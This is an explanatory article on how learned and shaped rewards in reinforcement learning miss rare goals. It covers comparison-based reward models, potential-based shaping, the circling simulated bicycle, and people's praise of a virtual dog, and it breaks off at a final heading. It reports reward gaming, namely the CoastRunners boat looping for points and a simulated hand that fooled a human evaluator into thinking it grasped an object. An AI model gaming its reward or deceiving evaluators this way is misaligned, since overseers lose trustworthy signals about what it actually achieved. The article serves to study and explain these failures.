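# Why learned rewards can miss rare but important goals

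## Rewards, rare goals and what a person's feedback can reveal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. The reward is easy to define for some tasks, such as chess, where a program can get a point for each win. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write it down, so engineers train a second system to predict what people approve of and use its predictions as the reward. Researchers tried this approach on video games and simulated robots before ChatGPT made it widely known.

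Rewards learned from human judgments can work poorly when the outcome people want is rare. They can give credit for steps toward a goal, or for something that resembles it, and little extra for the goal itself. A system trained on such a reward may come close to the goal and stop there, or produce convincing imitations of success. Examples range from a simulated bicycle in 1998 to robots and language models in 2025 and 2026.

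### A corridor with a prize at its end

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a row of ten cells, and there is a prize in cell 10. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its two actions are a step left and a step right. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always step right". Stepping into cell 10 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0.

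The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over the run. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a robot in cell 9 that steps right has a return of 1. From cell 8 the prize comes one step later and counts for 0.9. From cell 1 it comes eight steps later and counts for 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, so these returns are the values of the three cells for a robot that always steps right.

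| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on entering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | run over |

Only one cell has a reward, while the value rises along the whole corridor. Both numbers express, in a way, how good it is to be in a cell. Suppose an engineer gives the robot the value row as its reward. The robot can then step back and forth between cells 8 and 9, collecting 0.90 and 1.00 indefinitely, and has no incentive to enter cell 10. Mixing reward and value in a learned reward in this way is called reward-value conflation.

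The prize is a sparse goal, one whose reward comes in very few states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines the setting as a reward of one for entering a small set of goal states and zero for everything else. A robot therefore earns zero whether it turns back in cell 9 or never leaves cell 1, and the reward gives it no guidance until it first reaches the goal. Engineers often address this by adding shaping, which is extra reward for progress toward the goal.

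### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

Even specialists often get such additions wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many time steps as possible not hungry. The practitioners assigned points to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of them, the behaviour that scored best under their points differed significantly from what they had intended.

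A reward function can fail in that world by giving "hungry but not thirsty" at least as many points as "fed", because the best plan is then to walk to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' habit of scoring each situation by how good it seemed relative to the others, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the points over time.

The true reward is the score that expresses what the person wants, and a proxy reward is a score that the system trains on instead. Every proxy loses some of the information in the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a compression, in which quite different behaviours can get the same score. Reward hacking is when a system raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

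For some goals, nobody knows how to write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anybody can recognise a scrambled egg, but nobody knows how to define one as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A person could in principle score everything the robot does, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the judgments for the rest. With this method, an agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

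When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers of language models now also use that check as a reward in training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026), Lambert assigns learned rewards to preferences that are hard to quantify, such as style. Wang and colleagues point out that a check is still a proxy, because it tests only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

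### The comparison model

The standard way to gather judgments is to ask for comparisons. A person watches two clips, short segments of the agent's behaviour, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a clip lasted one to two seconds and an answer took three to five seconds. Training ran as a loop in which the agent practised using the reward model's current scores, people judged fresh clips of its behaviour, and the reward model adjusted to their answers.

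The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip. Write R1 for the sum of those numbers in clip 1 and R2 for the sum in clip 2. Each is a partial return, since it leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Lambert still calls it the canonical basis for a reward model. For a language model, two answers to the same prompt replace the two clips, and each answer typically gets a single score.

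Suppose clip 1 shows the robot walking from cell 8 into cell 10, and clip 2 shows it walking from cell 2 to cell 4. Under the true reward, R1 is 1 and R2 is 0. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the formula gives 2.72/3.72, or 0.73, so it predicts that people choose the clip with the prize 73% of the time. If they choose it 95% of the time, training will widen the gap between R1 and R2 to about 2.9, where the formula gives 0.95.

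Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer, so less probable answers bring larger penalties. When people prefer clip 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the model predicts equal rewards for the two clips, 0.31 if it predicts a reward for clip 1 that is higher by 1, and 0.05 if it is higher by 3. Once the model ranks the clips correctly, training does less and less to widen the gap between their rewards.

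The formula infers the size of a reward only from how consistently people choose, so it can underestimate a goal that matters much more than anything else. If someone always prefers the prize to an empty corridor and always prefers cell 5 to cell 1, their answers are equally strong evidence for both preferences and don't show which matters more. Mistakes make this worse. If 5% of the answers are slips, the fitted gap settles near 2.9 whether the prize is worth ten times as much as cell 5 or ten thousand times as much. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Predicted agreement then can't exceed 95%, and a few slips no longer keep the fitted gap small.

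The formula also does not fix the reward's zero point. Adding the same constant to every moment of two equally long clips leaves the prediction unchanged, but it may change the robot's behaviour a good deal. With an extra 0.5 in every cell, entering cell 10 earns 1.5 once and ends the run, while wandering about earns 0.5 a step forever, a discounted total of 5, so the robot does best to avoid the prize. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) regularly rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. They also hid the ends of games from the agent, so that play became one continuous run. In an endless run, a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

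In principle, comparisons can reveal the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the probabilities of all answers, over all possible fragments of behaviour, determine the reward of every step that can occur. But the proof relies on very flexible questions, such as comparing one step with no behaviour at all, and on knowing exactly how often people would give each answer. Real projects fall far short of these conditions. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

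When the prize is rare, comparisons provide even less evidence of its value. If one clip in a hundred shows the prize, about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one clip with it. Christiano and colleagues asked people for 700 comparisons in each of their simulated robot tasks, of which about 14 would directly test what such a prize is worth. Most of the others would compare two stretches of empty corridor. Christiano and colleagues met such ties in Atari games with sparse rewards, where a program that answered in place of people often found no points in either clip. They judged ties informative as long as there are not too many. A tie helps establish that the empty stretches are equal, but not how much more the prize is worth. The formula also doesn't account for people's tendency to consider what will probably happen next when they judge a clip.

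### Three faults in a learned reward

The corridor's true reward is the same everywhere except at the far end, where it is much higher. A learned reward can differ from this in three ways that matter for rare goals.

**Reward on the means.** Here the spike is in place, but the floor has a bump at cell 5, perhaps because people liked to see the robot make progress. From cell 5, walking on to the prize is worth 0.66. Stepping off the bump and back on again, for ever, is worth 0.47 if the bump pays 0.1 and 0.95 if it pays 0.2. A small bonus thus leaves the best behaviour alone, and one twice as large keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor for good. (Shaping theory gives conditions under which such bonuses are safe.)

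**A flattened goal.** In this picture, the spike has become the edge of a plateau. Cells 8 and 9 give a reward of 0.9 and cell 10 gives 1, so the prize still ranks first. If the robot can stay in cell 10 and collect 1 at every step, its discounted return is 10, compared with 9 for pacing between cells 8 and 9, and a modest learning error can hide the difference. If the run ends at the prize, entering cell 10 yields only 1 while pacing still yields 9, so the robot should never enter. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. The plateau preserves that order among individual cells but can fail to preserve it among whole runs.

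Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed this flattening in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted the output of a standard reward model for clips of a simulated robot arm closing a box. Within each clip the predicted rewards were almost flat, and the decisive moments did not stand out as they did in the true reward. They argue that this happens because a comparison constrains only a clip's total. Once the preferred clip has the higher total, they write, training stops pushing the two apart, and most states drift to similar average scores. The push actually weakens and never quite stops, as the penalties above show. But they are right about totals, since three steps worth a third each predict a person's choice exactly as well as one step worth 1.

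Gao and colleagues then weighted each moment of a clip by its similarity to an expert's demonstration. With 100 comparisons, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. The improved method had an expert demonstration to learn from and the standard one did not, so this large gain cannot all be credited to a less flat reward. Flatness also does not always hurt, since the standard method already succeeded 98% of the time at pulling a lever.

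*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) gives a more recent example, from navigation. The predicted reward for an agent in a simulated maze stayed high across most of the room containing the goal and did not peak at the goal. In one illustrated run, the agent moved in and out of the room, doubled back close to the goal and ran out of time. An agent whose predicted value rose steadily over the last five metres reached the goal. The flat prediction came from how the system represented the maze and involved no human judgments, so flattening can happen without human feedback.

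**No reward at the goal.** The learned reward is zero in all ten cells, or positive in every cell except cell 10, where the prize is. This can happen when nobody judged a clip that showed the prize. If the reward is zero in all ten cells, every policy earns the same reward, so a better learning algorithm won't help.

Any of these faults could make a robot loiter in cell 9, so finding the cause requires inspecting the reward. The cause matters because each fault has a different remedy. A bonus on the means may need to be removed or restructured, a flattened goal needs judgments that compare success with near success, and a missing goal needs examples of the goal.

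### Rare harms

A rare but important state can also be a failure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions, and notes that the occasional feedback may be positive or negative. If the corridor contained a pit instead of the prize, a learned reward could miss it in much the same ways.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes several methods that could ask the user about an unsafe state only after the agent had visited it. The agent seldom visited such states during training, so the reward model never learned to mark them as bad, and once deployed the agent frequently got caught in a trap region. When the user was shown hypothetical behaviour instead, the resulting reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent had visited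 none of them.

It is harder to spot when a learned reward understates a harm. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, studied rewards inferred from demonstrations of a task. Many different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour, so the method has trouble distinguishing a catastrophe, such as injuring a person, from an outcome that is merely undesirable. In the corridor, a robot that never slips will avoid the pit in the same way whether the penalty for a fall is 1 or 1,000, so the demonstrations look identical. If it has a 1% chance of slipping on each pass, the expected penalty is 0.01 or 10, and the robot would ignore the pit in the first case and take a long detour in the second. People become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible, so Hanslope and Aitchison added signals of carefulness, which allowed the method to separate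 the two kinds of outcome.

### Saying too little and saying too much

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) formally defines when an objective contains too little or too much, relative to a target behaviour, which is a particular sequence of states and actions. An objective is correct if the target behaviour is optimal under it. It is under-specified if some other behaviour is optimal too. It is over-specified if the target is the only optimal behaviour but a smaller objective would also make it the only one. The size of a reward is the number of non-zero entries it has.

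In the corridor, a reward of zero everywhere is under-specified because anything the robot does is optimal. The single reward in cell 10 is minimal. Adding 0.1 in cell 5 makes it over-specified, because the extra reward is unnecessary and the robot still walks straight to cell 10. An over-specified reward in this sense is still correct. Raising the bonus to 0.2 makes the robot pace around cell 5, so the reward is now wrong and no longer counts as over-specified.

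Rani and colleagues tested which error people make. In the main study, 15 participants, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, watched videos of simple tasks, such as a robot carrying a suitcase to another room. For each task they specified the objective twice, once as a list of facts that should hold at the end and once as a table of points.

| Outcome, share of answers | List of goals | Table of rewards |
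|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 4% | 2% |
| Correct, over-specified | 13% | 36% |
| Correct, under-specified | none | 9% |
| Incorrect | 82% | 53% |

Participants more often included too much than too little, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The most common mistake in the goal lists was to include an intermediate fact, such as the robot holding the suitcase, when the robot had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. People described the procedure along with the result. This did less harm in a table of rewards, because the table can give points for both an intermediate step and the end result. In two follow-up studies, with 5 and 15 participants, every correct answer was over-specified, for both goals and rewards.

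The study is small and describes its findings as preliminary. Each task had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. Participants also wrote out their objectives, which is different from comparing clips. Still, an inclination to reward the steps as well as the result appeared among people who had just watched the task completed, and one would expect that inclination to produce a bump in the middle of the corridor.

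From here on, "over-specification" is used more broadly than in Rani and colleagues' definition. It means any reward beyond the one for the goal itself, whether for steps toward the goal or for appearing to have reached it, including extra reward that changes the best behaviour. By this definition, bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2 in cell 5 are both over-specification, though only the 0.2 bonus keeps the robot from the prize.

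## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, taught a computer program to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first task, which was only to stay upright. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

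An agent can't easily tell from a fall which action caused it. If it turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle tips over, any of those turns may have caused the fall, and some may have helped keep the bicycle upright. Randløv attributes the slow learning partly to this sparse feedback. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

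Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the bicycle a destination, so the agent had to steer toward it while balancing. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They acknowledge that their reward function favoured the circling, in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

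On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, each lap takes the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then 100 metres back. The agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away. It had learned to earn this reward well, but the reward didn't match the intended task. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

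A racing game produced a similar result 18 years later. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues class the points for targets as badly designed shaping. But unlike the bicycle's bonus, these points were the game's own score, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score meant a good race.

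### A loop that earns a profit

A ring of four cells, A, B, C and D, is enough to reproduce the circling. The goal is just outside the ring, next to C. On the map, A is three steps from the goal, B and D are two, and C is one. The bicycle cannot reverse, so it rides from A to B to C, then either turns off to the goal or continues through D back to A. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

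If each step that brings the bicycle closer also earns a bonus of 1, and a step away earns no bonus, every lap earns 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning off at C is worth 2 (1 for the prize and 1 for a last bonus), while circling forever from C is worth about 4.5. Collecting the prize would be the best policy only if the prize exceeded 3.5. Without discounting, no finite prize would be large enough.

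Penalizing each step does not necessarily help. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for each step in the right direction, and gets 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward and a step back still add up to a gain of 1 point, so the agent can score higher by going back and forth than by finishing.

One way to check a reward is to add it up over a whole run. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox does this for a grid world that gives 1 point for each step toward the goal and 0 for any other step. The total, called the return, is the number of steps toward the goal, so the task becomes taking as many of those steps as possible, and arriving would end the run. If the engineer instead gives 0 for a step toward the goal and −1 for any other, circling loses points. But the return then depends on which steps the engineer believes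 are wrong, so the reward fails if the goal moves or the engineer has misjudged the route. If every step until arrival gets −1, the return is the negative of the travel time, and the engineer doesn't have to judge which route is best.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are always safe. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For a step from state s to state s', the agent receives its usual reward plus

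F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the reverse. The potential works like height on a hillside, where every metre climbed on a round trip is a metre to descend.

A natural potential in the ring is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 in A, −2 in B and D, −1 in C and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus, γ = 1 | Potential-based bonus, γ = 0.9 |
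|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C to D | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| D to A | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Without discounting, the potential-based bonuses for a lap are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, they do not sum to zero over one lap, but circling still brings no advantage. A bicycle that rides from A straight to the goal collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0, or 3.0 in bonuses. A bicycle that circles forever from A also collects a discounted total of 3.0. Riding to the goal is therefore better, because it earns the same bonuses plus the prize.

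The reason is visible when one writes out the discounted bonuses of a run through states s0, s1, s2 and so on:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

Each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s1) or γ²Φ(s2), appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, so after n steps only −Φ(s0) and γⁿΦ(sn) are left. In an endless discounted run, γⁿΦ(sn) shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s0), which depends on where the run began and not on what the agent did.

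Klassen presents a version of the proof that also covers chance events. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

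If a run ends after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sn) does not shrink away, so it acts as a bonus or penalty for stopping unless the potential at the end is zero. In the corridor with the prize in cell 10, an extra 0.5 for every step made endless wandering worth 5 and the prize only 1.5. That constant is itself potential-based, with a potential of −5 in every cell, because 0.9 × (−5) + 5 is 0.5. The error was leaving the potential at −5 in the last cell. With zero there, the step into cell 10 earns the prize of 1 plus a bonus of 5, which is more than the 5 from wandering. The potential must be zero at every kind of ending, including a fall or a time limit.

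Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy score best. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.1 in cell 5 does no harm, although a bonus of 0.2 does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the result by describing, for a given task, all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. An engineer who knows the environment well therefore has more freedom than the 1999 theorem suggests, but must check each case.

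### How experts shape in practice

Most engineers neither use the safe form nor do that checking. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, adjusting it after seeing what the trained agent did. In the study with the hungry and thirsty agent, 30 practitioners, more than half of them doctoral students, had an hour to do the same. They chose a learning algorithm and its settings as well as a reward, and the ten best entries earned an extra $10. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

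The true reward in that world is one point for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the true reward. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, which gives the 53% failure rate.

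One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. This reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy under it is to stay hungry but not thirsty. In the smaller of the two grids used, the walk to the food is then up to nine steps long, and the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. After nine steps, it would still be able to eat only about 39% of the time, so it earns more by staying beside the water for half a point per step. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". Overall, 83% of the experts rated the four combinations of hunger and thirst by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

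Trial and error also tuned the rewards to a particular learner. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least in the easier layout. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant tried a reward that led an agent to earn about 138,000 points of true reward during training, but chose another that led it to earn about 1,000. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reshuffled the ranking almost completely, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two orders (1 would mean the same order). An agent's success in training is therefore poor evidence that its reward is right.

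The study covers one small grid world, and an hour is a short time, so the percentages may not carry over to real projects. But Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found near-universal flaws in published rewards for self-driving cars. Knox reports in the lecture that 13 of the 19 papers reviewed used shaping. Of the eight of these that the team examined most fully, none separated the shaping from the true reward or used a recognised safe method. Seven of nine rewards gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving the car parked. For example, if a drive earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 point for the crash, it scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

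### Why engineers shape anyway

An agent can't learn from a success it never has, so rewarding only the goal may not fix these failures. If reaching a goal takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and one wrong choice ends the attempt, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 40 choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion. Similarly, a bicycle that falls within seven metres won't reach a destination across town by chance, however many times it starts.

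Sparse feedback is workable when it is sure to arrive. Randløv describes an agent by the researcher Gerald Tesauro that learned backgammon to nearly expert level from wins and losses alone. It needed more than a million games against itself, but each of them ended in a win or a loss. The balancing bicycle was in the same position, since every fall brought a penalty. Failed attempts at a distant goal bring no such feedback. (A reward can also be correct and still too flat to learn from quickly, a difficulty that language models share.)

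Potential-based shaping guides the agent without the usual risk and can speed up learning. Klassen describes tests by Ng and colleagues in a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, and agents trained with it learned faster than agents trained without it. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and a potential based on the number of flags collected also helped.

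The advantage in speed is smaller on complex machines. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the safe form with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that it makes training converge only marginally faster. But the safe form was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses, which reduces trial and error. Ordinary shaping is still the norm in robotics. The theorem also concerns the best policy, and a real agent with limited training may end up with a worse one. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, such as that the learner keeps a separate entry for every state, which a neural network does not do.

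Knox advises first writing an aligned reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function. Engineers can then track both returns during training. If the bicycle's shaped return climbs while its true return stays at zero, they will know something is wrong before anyone plots its route.

### Shaping that nobody chose

That advice is hard to follow when the reward comes from human judgments. A reward model outputs a single number with any guidance already mixed in, and the true reward isn't recorded separately. Human judgments can include guidance because people look ahead. Someone who compares a robot arriving in cell 9 with a robot arriving in cell 5 will probably prefer the first, since cell 9 is close to the prize. The standard method assumes that this preference reflects reward inside the clips, so it assigns the reward to cell 9.

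In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reject the hypothesis that this is harmless, or even helps by leading the agent along the route a person would take. They prove that, if people judge a step by the value of the state it leads to, the standard method can learn that value, plus a constant, as the reward.

Value would make an excellent potential. If Φ is the corridor's value row, a step right from cell 8 to cell 9 earns 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90, which is 0. A step left from cell 9 to cell 8 earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 1.00, a loss of 0.19. Entering cell 10 earns the prize of 1 minus the potential of cell 9, which is also 0. Since every step right earns 0 and every step left loses reward, the robot can tell immediately which action is better. If it received the values themselves as reward, instead of the differences between them, it would never take the prize.

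Many reward models could not take the safe form even by chance, because they score a state without regard to the one before it. Suppose such a model adds a bonus for entering cell 5. The bonus is the same whether the robot comes from cell 4 or cell 6, so the formula γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can produce it only if those two cells have equal potentials. By the same argument, cells 6 and 8 must have equal potentials, so the potential cannot rise steadily toward the prize. The theorem therefore does not cover a learned score that rises along the corridor. Such a score may still be harmless, depending on its size and on whether the agent can return to the same place, but the people giving the judgments control neither.

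OpenAI's post on the boat race suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going around in circles. That might have worked if somebody had watched the laps in the lagoon and given them low ratings. Krakovna and colleagues caution that a learned reward can be wrong too, and cite a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. People can even create a loop that earns reward by praising each good move, as the trainers of a virtual dog did.

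## People who trained a virtual dog with praise and punishment

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a virtual dog on a map of three by three tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

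In the first experiment, 39 online workers each watched 24 different dogs each take one step, covering every possible step on the map. After each step, they moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues coded the slider from −1 to +1, with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5. The participants knew the dogs were supposed to learn to walk into the house on their own.

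Ho and colleagues then added up each person's feedback along a loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. The first three steps follow the path, the next two go through the garden, and the last returns to the starting tile. The total averaged +1.20 per lap and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that maximised its rewards would repeat a loop with a positive total indefinitely and never enter the house, which it could do only once. Participants couldn't fix this by giving a larger reward for entering the house, because the slider stopped at +1. They would have had to praise less along the way or punish more in the garden.

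When Ho and colleagues asked, 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. This suggests that most of them thought dogs do add up praise and scolding.

A longer paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), analysed the same data more generally. For each participant, it computed the behaviour that would earn the highest total feedback with a discount factor of 0.99. In 38 of 39 cases, that behaviour led the dog back to a tile it had already visited. The paper also repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half had a slider with only physical feedback, such as a shock or a biscuit, and half had only words. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created a loop that gave the dog more reward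 than punishment, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

Most of the feedback in the original group followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen judged the tile the dog was on instead of the step it took, and rewarded it for walking on the path even when it was heading away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this second pattern state training. It creates an even easier loop, because the dog can collect a reward on every step by pacing along the path. Most of these sixteen had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it.

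### Teachers who kept praising

Judging isolated steps is an unusual way to train a dog, and people might correct themselves when they follow one dog over time. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog's movements were scripted so that it improved steadily, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. Participants still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

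The participants reduced their praise as the dog improved. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a version with 41 people and seven perfect days in a row. By the end, the average for the loop had fallen to +0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero. But people still rewarded the intermediate steps, so other loops may still have yielded a net positive reward.

The most informative test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran it three times with 180 people each, twice with a virtual dog and once with a virtual child. Each person trained one of six learning programs for ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised the sum of the feedback, while the other two treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Nearly all the learners learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably reached the goal.

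Teachers with a reward-maximising dog could watch it wander up and down the path day after day, and they had been promised a bonus that depended on its performance. Yet they did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. A simulated teacher that punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and rewarded the dog only for arriving, succeeded with all six programs, so the task was teachable.

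Among the reward-maximising programs, those that were better at finding the highest total reward tended to be harder to train. A weaker one sometimes learned to walk to the house because it hadn't found the loop. Improving the learning algorithm can therefore make the outcome worse when the feedback contains a loop.

### Feedback as a comment on an action

Ho and colleagues conclude that people mainly use reward and punishment to tell a learner whether an action was right. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet expects the child to learn that this was the right thing to do, not to work out how to get as many stickers as possible.

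The two successful programs put this idea into a formula. They start with a set of policies that the teacher might have in mind and update the probability of each one:

P(policy, given the feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback 1, given the policy) × P(feedback 2, given the policy) × …

The dog's map allows 2,592 policies, each assigning an action to each of the eight tiles outside the house. Praise for stepping up from the first tile makes every policy that goes up from there more probable, and a scolding makes those policies less probable. The program then takes the action that the teacher most probably wants. It never adds the praise for one step to the praise for the next, so walking in a loop brings no benefit.

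Ho and colleagues designed the map so that sensible comments would produce a loop with a net reward, and the experiments do not show how often this happens elsewhere. The formula also does not explain why teachers praised a dog less once it had mastered the task, or why many praised steps in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that teachers who praised wrong steps may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path". Still, teachers' failure to adjust when the dog wandered is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give rewards for the learner to maximise.

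Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms that treat feedback as communication and account for the trainer's habits. Some trainers stay silent to show that an action was fine and others to show that it was wrong, but a program that records silence as a reward of zero treats both the same.

Approval can also refer to something the learner has not done yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. The trainers used rewards both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it did next, such as by rewarding an object they wanted it to pick up. A standard learning algorithm credits such a reward to what the robot has already done, so a click meant to encourage a robot standing in cell 9 of the corridor becomes a reward for having arrived there. Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers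 a separate way to direct the robot's attention, and its learning improved on several measures.

Marklund and colleagues see an early version of the problem with today's learned rewards in the 2015 dog experiment. The parallel is not exact, because comparing two clips is a different task from praising a step. But in both cases a person's judgment reflects how good an action is for reaching the goal, and the algorithm treats that judgment as an immediate reward.

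### Why approval can keep an agent from the goal

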